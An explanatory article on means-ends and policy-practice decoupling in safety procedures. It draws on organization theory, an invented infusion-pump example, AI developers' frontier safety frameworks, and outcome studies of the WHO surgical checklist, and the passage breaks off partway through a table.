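# Means-ends decoupling in organizational risk and safety procedures

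## Two ways a safety procedure can fail

In organization theory, means-ends decoupling occurs when an organization carries out a rule, often conscientiously, but the rule has little or no effect on the outcome it is meant to achieve. An older and better-known term, policy-practice decoupling, describes an organization that adopts a rule but does not carry it out. Both terms apply to safety procedures, meaning the tests, checklists, reviews and sign-offs that organizations use to try to prevent harm.

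Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein. Its safety manual requires engineers to run every software update on a test bench for 24 hours before hospitals receive it, because a software fault could deliver an overdose. In the first year, engineers facing tight deadlines skip the test for most updates, and an update with an overdose fault reaches hospitals. Management then enforces the rule, and in the second year engineers test every update for the full 24 hours and keep logs to prove it. But the fault appears only when the pump runs on a low battery, and the bench runs on mains power, so an update with the same fault passes the test and reaches hospitals.

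The first year is a case of policy-practice decoupling and the second a case of means-ends decoupling. The two are equally bad for the patients, but the difference matters to the company. The crackdown was a sensible response to skipped tests, but it could not fix the power supply. An auditor who checked the logs would have found the first failure but not the second.

### Where the terms come from

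The idea of decoupling goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Meyer and Rowan asked why modern organizations have so many departments, programmes and procedures when researchers kept finding that daily work followed them only loosely. They answered that these structures bring legitimacy. Courts, customers, professions and the state expect a proper organization to have them, and an organization that adopts them gains support and protects itself from charges of negligence, whether or not the work improves. In one of their examples, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid looking negligent and, in the extreme, to stop the state from closing the building. The signs serve this purpose even if nobody enforces them.

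Such rules often get in the way of the work. Organizations then tend to keep the rule officially, let people get things done informally, and avoid inspections that would document the gap between the rule and the practice. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

For decades most researchers took "decoupling" to mean a gap between policy and practice, which Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory*, call the "classic" notion. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this reading obscured a second gap, between means and ends, which they named means-ends decoupling. They thought it had become more common and more consequential than the first as outsiders pressed organizations to follow their own policies.

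The idea was not entirely new. Meyer and Rowan had already remarked that a sick worker must see a doctor who uses accepted procedures, and that whether the treatment works matters less. Bromley and Powell separated cases like this, in which the procedure is followed but may not work, from other kinds of decoupling and treated them as a distinct problem. Researchers on corporate social responsibility have since taken up the problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues for studying what companies' programmes do for society and the environment, because researchers had mostly asked whether companies carry them out.

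### Implementation failure and theory failure

Evaluators of social programmes had made a similar distinction much earlier. Suchman (1969), in *Evaluating Educational Programs*, described a programme as an activity meant to change a causal process, which should in turn produce a desired effect. He called it programme failure when the activity does not change the process, and theory failure when the process changes but the effect does not follow. One of his examples is an obesity clinic. An evaluator can find out whether people who attend lose weight, but whether losing weight prevents heart disease is a question for medical research, and the answer does not depend on how well the clinic is run.

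Later evaluators mostly write "implementation failure" where Suchman wrote "program failure", and the meaning has shifted slightly. A textbook chapter, *The Essence of Program Theory*, defines implementation failure as "not done right" and theory failure as "done right but still did not work". Suchman's term is broader. If a weight-loss clinic fills every session but its patients lose no weight, that is program failure in his scheme, even though the staff did everything the plan required. An organization theorist would call it means-ends decoupling. Implementation failure in the later sense is close to policy-practice decoupling, and theory failure is one form of means-ends decoupling.

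The textbook chapter uses the deliberately silly example of a programme that gives each participant seven apples a week to keep the doctor away. If the participants' health does not improve because nobody delivered the apples, that is implementation failure. If they ate the apples but their vitamin C levels did not rise, the theory failed at an early link. If the levels rose but health did not improve, it failed at a late one. Someone who measured only the apples supplied to the programme and the participants' health could not tell these failures apart.

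The case where the apples arrive but people leave them in the bowl is harder to classify. The chapter calls it a failure of engagement or adherence, but it could be either kind of decoupling, depending on what the written rule requires. If the rule is "deliver seven apples a week", the staff followed it and the gap lies between means and ends. If the rule is "participants eat an apple a day", nobody followed it. An organization that writes an undemanding rule will therefore comply with it very well, and all its failures will be of the means-ends kind.

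Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976) raised a second complication in *Evaluation Research*. They argued that programme failure, in which a programme does not change what it should change, is also a reason to doubt the theory behind it. One study they reviewed followed patients who left state mental hospitals for a Florida county where thirty-three organizations had built a programme to coordinate their care, and compared them with patients in a similar county that had no coordinator. In the coordinated county, 71.9% of patients received services from community agencies, against 91.7% in the other, and 46.9% went back to hospital, against 38.5%. A comparison of two counties without random assignment proves little about cause, but this one shows how hard it can be to tell a failed programme from a wrong theory. Chatterjee and colleagues suspected that referrals had broken down, and they also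 took the results as support for theories that trace mental illness to social conditions which no coordinator could change.

The two kinds of failure get harder to tell apart as the chain of steps between a procedure and its intended outcome gets longer. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss described every policy as a theory that if people do A, then B will happen. For a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people, she listed fifteen assumptions, including that news of the course reaches them, the trainers turn up, employers hire the graduates, and the graduates stay in the job. By her account, even the best such schemes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent.

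Suppose, for illustration, that a procedure depends on a chain of ten links, each of which holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the procedure can have almost no effect even though an investigator would find no single broken part.

Most compliance checking rests on what Weiss later called "implementation theory", the belief that if staff carry out the plan with enough quality, intensity and fidelity, the results will come (quoted in *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, an essay on her 1997 article). Experience with social programmes gives little support to that belief as a default. Rossi (1978) thought properly evaluated programmes showed little or no effect so often that one could earn a modest side income by betting on it. Safety procedures differ from social programmes and may do better, but it would take outcome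 data to know.

### Compliance multiplied by effect

A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters in practice. Let *c* be the share of cases in which people follow the rule, and *e* the share of harm that the rule prevents when they follow it. Then:

share of harm prevented = *c* × *e*

In an invented example, one pump maker has a test bench that prevents 60% of the harm from faulty updates when engineers use it, but they use it for only 20% of updates. A second pump maker tests 95% of its updates, but on a bench that prevents only 10% of the harm.

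| | *c* | *e* | Harm prevented now | With full compliance (*c* = 1) | With a good bench (*e* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First maker | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% | 60% | 12% |
| Second maker | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% | 57% |

The two companies have nearly the same number of injured patients, with slightly more at the second if anything, but they need opposite remedies. A regulator who forced both to test every update would gain 48 percentage points at the first company and half a point at the second. The second needs a different test bench, and until it has one, further effort on compliance is almost wasted.

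The formula assumes that *e* is the same in all cases and that the cases people skip carry no more harm than the rest, but neither assumption is reliable.

People may well follow a rule where it suits the work and skip it where it doesn't. If the first maker's bench would prevent only 10% of the harm from the updates that engineers now skip, full compliance would bring the total to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%, which is well below 60%. Harm can also be concentrated in the skipped cases. If a third maker tests 95% of its updates on the good bench and rushes out the other 5% untested, and those 5% carry half of all the harm, the formula gives 57% prevented but the true figure is 30%. So *c* × *e* is a rough guide to where the problem is, and anyone with data on individual cases should use that data instead.

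### Bad faith, paper compliance and weak doses

Neither definition depends on motive. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the confidence people display in a decoupled organization is "in no way fraudulent", and they thought it might even be the most reasonable way to get people to do good work under awkward rules. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice for different reasons, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without anyone planning it.

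If people can fail to carry out a rule without bad faith, they can certainly carry out a useless one without it. The engineers in the second year of the pump example trusted their bench test. A company could also choose a test because it expects the test to find nothing, which would be means-ends decoupling in bad faith. But bad faith needs separate evidence, because a test's inability to detect a problem does not establish why the company chose it.

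Paper compliance, by contrast, falls under policy-practice decoupling. If an engineer signs the form without switching on the bench, the company has a record of a test that never happened. *c* therefore depends on fidelity, which is how closely people's actions match the procedure, based on observation and not on records alone.

Confusing the two failures can make a good rule look ineffective. Suppose a company requires its engineers to test every update on a bench. The forms show 95% compliance, but the engineers test only 30% of updates. If the bench prevents 60% of the harm when they use it, the company prevents 18% of the harm overall. An analyst who trusts the forms will divide 18 by 95, conclude that the bench prevents only about 19% of the harm when used, and recommend replacing it even though it works.

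A rule can also work, but too weakly. The apple chapter raises the possibility that vitamin C levels rose too little to make a difference, in which case the theory may be sound and the dose too low. A single measurement can't distinguish this from means-ends decoupling, because *e* is small in both cases and no agreed value separates them. It is more useful to ask whether a larger dose would help. Running the bench test for 240 hours instead of 24 may catch more of the faults that build up slowly, but it will never catch a fault that appears only when the battery is low.

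The evaluation theorist Chen says a treatment may appear to fail because it was too weak, or because the evaluator's measurement was too insensitive to detect a real effect. Insensitive measurement is a particular worry when disasters are rare. If a company has had no overdoses in five years, with or without the bench, it has learned very little about whether the bench prevents overdoses.

### Evaluation gates, risk reviews and frontier safety frameworks

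Companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted their own safety procedures, which can fail in the same two ways. An evaluation gate is a test whose result should decide whether the company may train a model further, use it internally or release it. The tests look for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organization that itself tests AI models, the most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A capability threshold is the level of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, set one such threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody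 can test for that directly, so developers use stand-ins. For its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The value of such a gate depends heavily on its sensitivity, the probability that it detects a danger that is present.

In a risk review, people weigh the test results and the safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Such a step is hard to avoid because the written policies leave much to judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the release of a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and somebody has to decide what is sufficient. Microsoft rates a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and says it prefers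 qualitative thresholds because understanding of these risks is still at an early stage. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which presumably leaves reviewers less room for judgement.

A frontier safety framework is the published policy that connects the gate to the review. The developer sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests whether the model reaches it, adds safeguards if it does, and then decides whether to go ahead. The safeguards are mainly security against theft of the model and limits on what users can get it to do. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the High threshold, and during development for a model at the Critical threshold, whatever the plans for release. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and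 eight gave conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

A duty to comply acts on *c*. How well developers meet it is an empirical question, and so is the size of *e*, which for a framework is itself a product. If the test raises the alarm in half of the dangerous cases, and the safeguards that follow prevent half of the harm in those cases, the framework prevents a quarter of the harm with every step carried out to the letter. (Those numbers are again invented.)

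Whether a weak capability test is a breach of policy or a case of means-ends decoupling depends on what the policy includes. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, so a half-hearted test that underestimates the model falls short of them. Under the other five, the same test could count as full compliance, and its failure to find the danger would be means-ends decoupling.

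## Theory: why a rule can be followed and still miss its goal

In Meyer and Rowan's account, an organization could adopt a rule, ignore it and keep its good name, because outsiders trusted it and did not look closely. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell begin by observing that outsiders now look much more closely. Management methods have spread through society, and demands for accountability and transparency have grown and now cover more subjects, from the natural environment to employee morale.

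Under this pressure, it becomes risky not to implement a rule. If an auditor asks for last year's test logs, a pump maker without any is in trouble, and the safest way to have logs is to run the tests. But the auditor asks for the same logs whether or not the tests can detect faults. So people follow useful rules, useless ones, and many whose usefulness nobody has established.

### When to expect each kind

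In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) attribute policy-practice decoupling to a lack of will or a lack of capacity. Two earlier findings they cite seem to fit. Drori and colleagues found that developing countries were less likely to implement national science policies, which suggests a lack of capacity. In the worldwide spread of stock exchanges, Weber and colleagues found more decoupling where coercion had driven adoption, which suggests a lack of will.

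Means-ends decoupling needs outside pressure strong enough to make an organization carry out a rule, while the link between the rule and its purpose remains unclear. Bromley and colleagues also expect it where an organization answers to several groups with conflicting ideas of good work. For example, a charity may competently run a management routine for its funders but never find a way to fit the routine to the charity's purpose.

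They looked for both kinds by interviewing the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning, which means writing a formal document that sets goals and a way to reach them. Ninety-three charities had a plan or were writing their first. Funders often required one as a condition of a grant or contract, and in other cases a board member or consultant had suggested it. Some charities came to believe fervently in their plans, while others struggled or failed to carry them out. The researchers thought it was unclear whether the sector's turn to business methods had helped reduce social problems.

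*Decoupling revisited* defines the "ends" in means-ends decoupling as the organization's own core goals, so a bank's recycling scheme counts as decoupled if it does nothing for banking, even if it recycles a great deal of paper. The end that matters for a safety procedure is preventing a particular harm. A pump test that saves patients therefore succeeds even if it does nothing for sales. A claim that means-ends decoupling is widespread may include programmes that work well but benefit someone other than the organization.

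### Complexity, reform and diverted resources

Bromley and Powell predict three consequences when organizations try to monitor and evaluate activities whose link to the goal is unclear, one of which is a more complex internal structure. Power (1997), who studied the spread of auditing, had already noticed organizations creating audit committees, internal auditors and audit officers to manage the external audit. The people in these posts actually do the work, so policy and practice match, but they do it in a separate unit, at some distance from the organization's purpose.

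Means-ends decoupling can also lead to perpetual reform. If nobody can tell whether last year's procedure worked, nobody can show that it needs no improvement, and after a disappointment the procedure is often the easiest thing for managers to change. Constant revision is weak evidence of decoupling, though, because an organization that learns from experience also revises its rules. The successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks could likewise reflect either decoupling or learning.

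The third consequence is that organizations often divert resources from their core goals. About half of the Bay Area charities had annual budgets below $200,000, so the hours spent on a plan presumably came out of a small total. In safety, the scarce resource is often the attention of people who know the equipment, and some of it goes into what the safety researchers Rae and Provan call safety work. An engineer who is filling in the bench log is not looking for problems with the batteries. A test with no effect on faults could leave patients worse off than no test if it uses up time in which somebody would have found a problem.

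### Three sources of opacity

In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) went further than Bromley and Powell, arguing that efforts to get people to follow a rule can weaken its effect. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as Fairtrade and the Marine Stewardship Council's label for fish. A shopper cannot tell from a banana how the grower treated the workers, so the shopper relies on the label.

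The argument begins with opacity, meaning that both outsiders and insiders find it hard to see what people do, what causes what, and what results. Wijen traces opacity to causal complexity, practice multiplicity and behavioural invisibility.

Causal complexity means that many factors affect an outcome and one another, and that outcomes sometimes affect their own causes. Poverty is one example. People in a causally complex field may not know what the current conditions are, what causes what, or what effects their own actions will have, and they learn little from trial and error.

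Practice multiplicity means that many organizations do the same job in different ways, often because they work in different climates, economies and cultures. A newcomer who learns by imitation may well copy the wrong practice.

Behavioural invisibility means that outsiders cannot observe how producers behave. A farm may be remote, a supplier may be too obscure to attract attention, and a shirt looks the same whoever sewed it. Producers who would rather not pay for compliance can therefore pretend to comply.

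All three could arise with infusion pumps. An overdose may require a combination of a software fault, a low battery and an alarm that a nurse has silenced. Hospitals use the same pump in different ways, and patients cannot watch the engineers at work.

### Inducements to comply

People who write rules for an opaque field have good reason to fear that nobody will follow their rules, because those who should comply may not notice what matters, may not want to act on it, or may not know how. Wijen matches an inducement to each obstacle.

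Concrete and uniform rules deal with attention. A grower can act on "no child labour" far more easily than on "promote social equity".

Strong incentives motivate producers to comply by combining rewards, such as a higher price or access to selective buyers, with inspection and the threat of losing the label. The rewards need this enforcement because a more valuable label also attracts more producers who want it without the expense of earning it. The Fair Labor Association, which monitors clothing and footwear producers, sends its auditors unannounced.

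Transferring best practices spreads knowledge, as when the coffee standard UTZ Certified gives farmers technical advice. It also makes inspection easier, because an auditor can check one prescribed method much faster than fifty different ones.

### How the inducements can defeat the goal

Wijen expects these inducements to raise compliance and thinks an opaque field needs them. But features that make a rule easy to enforce can also make it less effective at achieving its goal. His main illustration is Fairtrade's ban on child labour, which is concrete, applies to every producer and gives an inspector something definite to check. He quotes a 2012 investigation by the Forum of African Investigative Reporters, in which many small farmers said that enforcing the ban risked cutting their families' income, and with it their children's chances of going to school. A family could fully obey the ban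 and end up poorer, with children who neither work nor go to school, although Fairtrade's mission includes helping producers combat poverty.

The trouble in this case comes partly from causal complexity. The rule addresses one visible part of an interconnected problem, and suppressing that part creates problems elsewhere, which Wijen calls a waterbed effect. Uniformity also contributes, because a rigid rule excludes solutions that its writers did not foresee. Wijen suggests that the ban may be feasible only for producers with medium incomes, who can afford to do without their children's work. In a desperately poor region, he thinks, a standard might do better to limit children's hours and tasks and require the employer to provide schooling. A grower who thought of that arrangement independently could not adopt it, because the rule forbids all child labour.

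The example is weak evidence because the farmers spoke only of a risk, and the passage doesn't compare children's schooling before and after enforcement. Whether the ban fails also depends on its goal. If the goal is to stop children working, the ban succeeds whenever growers obey it, and it fails only against the broader goal of reducing poverty. Wijen gives a clearer example in fixed quotas for fish stocks, which may do more harm than good because fish migrate.

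The same argument applies fairly directly to the pump makers. Suppose a regulator responds to skipped tests by requiring every company to use the same test bench, 24-hour protocol and log format, and fines any company that deviates. Engineers now run the test every time. But an engineer who suspects a problem with the battery has to break the protocol to check it, or find time for a second test that earns the company no credit with the regulator.

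### What exactly trades off

Wijen describes a trade-off between the remedies for policy-practice decoupling and means-ends decoupling in highly opaque fields. The strictness that cures policy-practice decoupling tends to worsen means-ends decoupling, while the flexibility that would help with means-ends decoupling makes it easier for people to pretend to comply. He notes in a footnote that there is no trade-off between the two kinds of decoupling themselves. An organization can suffer from both at once, for instance by mostly ignoring a rule that would not have worked anyway.

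In the earlier formula, *c* × *e*, strictness raises compliance (*c*) and lowers the effect of complying (*e*). Wijen gives no equations, but an invented example shows what would follow. Let *r* run from 0, for a loose guideline, to 1, for a detailed rule with strict enforcement, and suppose that

*c* = 0.4 + 0.5*r*

*e* = 0.7 − 0.5*r*

| Strictness (*r*) | Compliance (*c*) | Effect when followed (*e*) | Harm prevented (*c* × *e*) |
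|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Tightening the rule increases protection up to *r* = 0.3 and reduces it after that. By *r* = 0.6, protection is back to its starting level, although compliance has risen from 40% to 70%. A regulator who sees only the compliance figures would keep tightening to *r* = 1, which gives the highest compliance and the lowest protection in the table. More generally, a small tightening increases protection as long as *c* rises by a larger proportion than *e* falls.

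Whether strict enforcement works therefore depends on how fast *e* falls as rules get stricter. If it barely falls, strict enforcement is good advice. Wijen accepts this for transparent fields, where he thinks the trade-off is less likely to occur. His example is athletics, where stringent anti-doping tests need not undermine fair play, although athletics is an odd example of transparency because dopers hide what they do. For highly opaque fields, he claims that adopting a rule will never fully achieve the rule's goals.

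### Three ways to soften it

Wijen thinks rule-makers can reduce the trade-off by working out a rule's side effects before they impose it. To do this, they can map the people and causes involved and run simulations or scenarios. He calls this a systemic mindset, and thinks it might lead a rule-maker to prefer limited hours plus schooling to a ban.

Rule-makers can also get people to internalize the goal by selecting applicants who already endorse it, training them regularly, and encouraging them to share their experiences, as some standards do through farmers' clubs. People who want the result need fewer rules, and rule-makers can trust them with more discretion.

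They can also create what he calls niche institutions, keeping a short list of principles for everyone and adding separate standards for particular settings. For example, small fisheries in developing countries have little data, so they need a different standard from the large cooperatives that the Marine Stewardship Council certifies.

Opacity also limits these remedies. A rule-maker can only simulate the causes she knows about. Wijen himself considers it naive to expect purely self-interested adopters to become believers, and where nobody can watch adopters, it is hard to tell who is sincere. Niche standards require somebody to decide which settings are different enough to need one, and producers who find the general rule expensive have an incentive to claim that theirs is. Still, the first remedy is useful in safety, because asking what an overdose fault might depend on takes little effort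 and might well have identified the battery.

### Haack and Schoeneborn's objections

Haack and Schoeneborn objected to the term "means-ends decoupling" in a commentary in the *Academy of Management Review*, which had published Wijen's article. They argue that calling it "decoupling" groups two different problems under one name. Policy-practice decoupling is about legitimacy. An organization adopts a policy symbolically to satisfy conflicting demands, and this works as long as its audience has confidence in it. When people carry out a rule and it does not work, the organization has, in their view, chosen an ineffective means, and the remedy is a technical matter of costs, performance and design.

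They also think the two concepts rest on incompatible assumptions. They read Meyer and Rowan's idea as part of social constructionism, which treats social facts as products of shared interpretation. Means-ends decoupling, by contrast, assumes that a goal stays fixed while someone measures how close the organization is to reaching it. If people settle on their goals partly by seeing what means they have, as the sociologist Joas held, there is no fixed goal for the means to be decoupled from.

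In *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, Wijen (2015) replied that Meyer and Rowan mention social constructionism only in passing, and that they too describe formal structures whose status as rational means to desirable ends is a myth. He added that policy-practice decoupling is open to the same charge, since it compares what people do with rules that somebody thought would be effective. Being theoretically "impure" concerned him much less than the idea that scholars of institutions should study symbolic adoption and leave the search for solutions to others, which he called outrageous.

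Wijen's position on compatibility is more convincing, at least on safety, because whether a patient received an overdose does not depend on how anyone interprets the goal. He says less about the merging of façades and mistakes. When a drug fails its trial and doctors stop using it, the word "ineffective" is enough. The pump test seems to need another word because auditors, customers and the company's own managers keep giving the company credit for a test that finds nothing. The definition of means-ends decoupling covers both the pump test and the drug during its trial, so anyone who uses the term to suggest a façade has to show separately that the organization gets credit for the practice.

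Haack and Schoeneborn also recall that Tolbert and Zucker asked in 1996 whether a structure can keep its symbolic power once everybody knows that it has almost no effect on behaviour. For means-ends decoupling, opacity offers a partial answer, because in an opaque field not everybody knows how little effect a structure has.

### Shifting ends and binding promises

The objection that ends shift over time is stronger. Haack and Schoeneborn point out that in disputes over deforestation or child labour, companies and their critics have clashing interests and must keep renegotiating their goals. The harm a safety procedure addresses may stay the same, but a company can still change the procedure's stated purpose. A pump maker that learns its test bench cannot detect the overdose fault might redescribe the test as a check on mains-powered operation. The company's documents would then no longer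 show a gap between means and ends, but patients would be no safer. Anyone diagnosing means-ends decoupling therefore has to fix the end in advance, rather than let the people who run the procedure choose it.

Their remaining objection is that the trade-off is static. Managers whose firm is accused of neglecting a policy often promise in public to do better. Haack and Schoeneborn cite research in which managers who had publicly committed to a value became "morally entrapped", because critics could criticize them for breaking their word. A policy that exists only on paper may therefore be put into practice later.

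Wijen conceded that symbolic adoption may turn into substantive implementation and that people's interpretations of a rule may partly converge. But he argued that they would never converge fully in an opaque field, because the same rule can be read in too many ways and because interests differ. A firm that cares mainly about profit will be tempted to evade expensive pollution controls no matter how often it meets the people who wrote them.

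The two sides are partly arguing about different gaps. A promise that binds a company to run its bench test raises *c* but does not by itself raise *e*, much like management's crackdown in the pump example. Haack and Schoeneborn also expect the conversation between firms and critics to bring means and ends closer together, but that seems to require someone in the conversation to find out that the means do not work, which opacity makes hard.

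Even so, the objection weakens one of Wijen's premises. He assumes that compliance in an opaque field requires detailed rules and strict enforcement. If public promises can produce compliance without them, people can comply and still have room to adapt, which makes the trade-off less severe. He cannot consistently rule this out, because his own remedy, internalization, relies on a similar process. The trade-off is then a tendency, strong in some circumstances and weak in others, and his later work seems closer to this view. *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness* (Wijen and Flowers, 2023) distinguishes systemic opacity, which comes from complex, diverse and changing settings, from behavioural opacity, which comes from people's difficulty in interpreting an issue and acting on it. The paper relates a standard's effectiveness to the type and degree of opacity the standard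 has to deal with.

### How often, and in which cases

Bromley and Powell based their view that means-ends decoupling is the more common kind on a review and critique of earlier research, not a count of cases. A count would require a list of procedures that people carry out and an estimate of each one's effect. The Bay Area study has a random sample, but its evidence on planning comes mainly from interviews with the charities' own leaders, and a director who uses her plan every week may still not know whether it helps anybody. Wijen's article is conceptual, and he asks other researchers to establish how far the trade-off exists. The findings are mixed in the outcome studies of sustainability standards that he cites. Some found benefits, while others found a modest effect, no effect or a negative one.

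The theory predicts means-ends decoupling where results are difficult to see, which is also where researchers will have the most trouble confirming it. Difficulty in seeing results does not itself show that a procedure has failed, because a clean record is as consistent with a good test as with a useless one.

A change in enforcement would be more informative. Suppose a regulator enforces the bench test more strictly and compliance doubles. If the test works and stricter enforcement does not make it less effective, the harm prevented should also roughly double. If the test never worked, injuries should not change. If Wijen is right about the field, injuries should fall by less than the rise in compliance would suggest, or even increase. Distinguishing these cases requires injury figures from before and after the stricter enforcement, and some way to rule out other causes of any change in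 injuries.

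## Outcome studies: did following the procedure reduce harm?

Researchers need data on both compliance and harm to tell whether a procedure is ineffective or just isn't being followed. Surgery has more of this data than most fields. Thousands of hospitals have adopted the same short procedure, the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, and enough patients die after surgery for researchers to compare death rates before and after its adoption.

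The checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are checks on the patient or equipment, such as whether the patient received antibiotics within the past hour and whether the sponge count is complete. Others are meant to get people talking. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose.

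### The eight-hospital study

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

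The study had no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the improvement. Haynes and colleagues kept the whole study under a year to limit this, since surgery rarely improves so much so quickly. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better work because they know somebody is studying them. The results were much the same whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but this does not fully rule out the effect, because staff knew about the study even when nobody was watching.

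The researchers tracked six of the safety steps directly, and teams carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after. Results varied widely between hospitals. At one of the poorer ones, the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. If a procedure works, the outcome it targets should improve as staff follow it more often, as happened here. But at a hospital in a high-income country, staff carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, one of only three statistically significant falls among the eight hospitals.

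Something other than the six steps must explain that fall. It could be the introductions and briefings, which the checklist required but the researchers could not measure. It could also be the Hawthorne effect or luck.

A longer study at one of the eight hospitals, in Auckland, gives some reason for caution. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024), a review of 13 studies, reports that Moore and colleagues compared about 20,000 Auckland patients from before and after the checklist. Deaths within 90 days fell from 4% to 3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Outcomes had also been improving throughout 2004 to 2013, and in a before-and-after comparison, any improvement already under way would look like an effect of the checklist.

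### Ontario

In 2010 Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Nearly every hospital adopted one within about two years, which created a natural experiment. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital's adoption with three months after it, excluding the three months immediately before and after adoption. It covered 101 hospitals, with 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after.

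The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in mortality. Six had significantly fewer complications, and three had significantly more.

The checklist may have saved some lives in Ontario even though the reduction in deaths was not statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The data do rule out, fairly convincingly, an effect as large as earlier studies had led people to expect from such a programme. A pooled analysis of three of those studies had put the reduction in deaths at 43%.

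Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% in every later period. Almost all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% for the first half of 2013, but that was nearly two years after the last operations in the comparison.

If these figures are accurate, staff followed the procedure and patients were hardly any safer, which makes Ontario a case of means-ends decoupling, or at least of a procedure much less effective than advertised. But the hospitals reported the figures themselves. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, judged whether the team had completed the checklist. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the figures in an editorial published alongside the study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* takes its title from that doubt. Urbach and colleagues also thought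 poor adherence might explain their result.

### Recorded use and observed use

More than 90% of the hospitals that answered a statewide survey in Colorado said they used the surgical safety checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues later had operating-room staff at ten hospitals secretly observe 854 operations (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). Teams almost always confirmed the patient and the procedure (95–99% of cases), but they completed other items much less often.

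| Item before the first incision | Share of operations in which the team covered it |
|---|---|
| Blood-clot prevention | 65% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 39% |
| Essential images on display | 36% |
| Team introductions | 30% |
| Expected blood loss | 19% |
| Expected length of the operation | 16% |

Some omissions may be harmless. People who operate together every day don't need to introduce themselves, and discussing expected blood loss matters little in a routine hernia repair. But observers wrote in 9% of their reports that most of the team was not paying attention, and in another 4% that the team was "just going through the motions".

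The Colorado study compares a survey of hospitals with observations of operations, so the two figures don't describe the same events. Two other studies that Biffl and colleagues summarize compare records with practice more directly. Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations at five British hospitals where administrative audits had recorded 95% checklist use. They saw active participation in 73% of operations and heard all the required information in 55%. Levy and colleagues found that staff had documented the pre-incision checks as complete in 100% of cases, although teams had performed most of the items incorrectly or not at all.

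This can happen even when staff believe in the procedure. O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical checklists*, surveyed 107 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses at an Irish hospital whose audits showed the checklist in general use. In all three groups, the most common response was "strongly agree" to the statement that the checklist improves patient safety, but "strongly disagree" to the statement that everyone stops and listens during it. Several anaesthetists complained that the checks came while they were busy with the patient's airway. O'Connor and colleagues warned that a checklist applied without rigour could create a false sense of security and make surgery less safe.

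### What a null result can mean

None of these observers was in Ontario, so nobody knows how often teams there completed the checklist. As with the pump maker's signed forms, trusting the records could make a good procedure look weak. The table shows the overall reduction in deaths divided by three possible shares of operations with a complete checklist, two of them taken from other countries. The 39% comes from a Dutch hospital that van Klei and colleagues studied after checklists became mandatory there.

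| Share of operations with a complete checklist | Implied effect of a complete checklist, if deaths fell 9% overall | The same, if deaths fell 20% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (as Ontario hospitals reported) | 9% | 20% |
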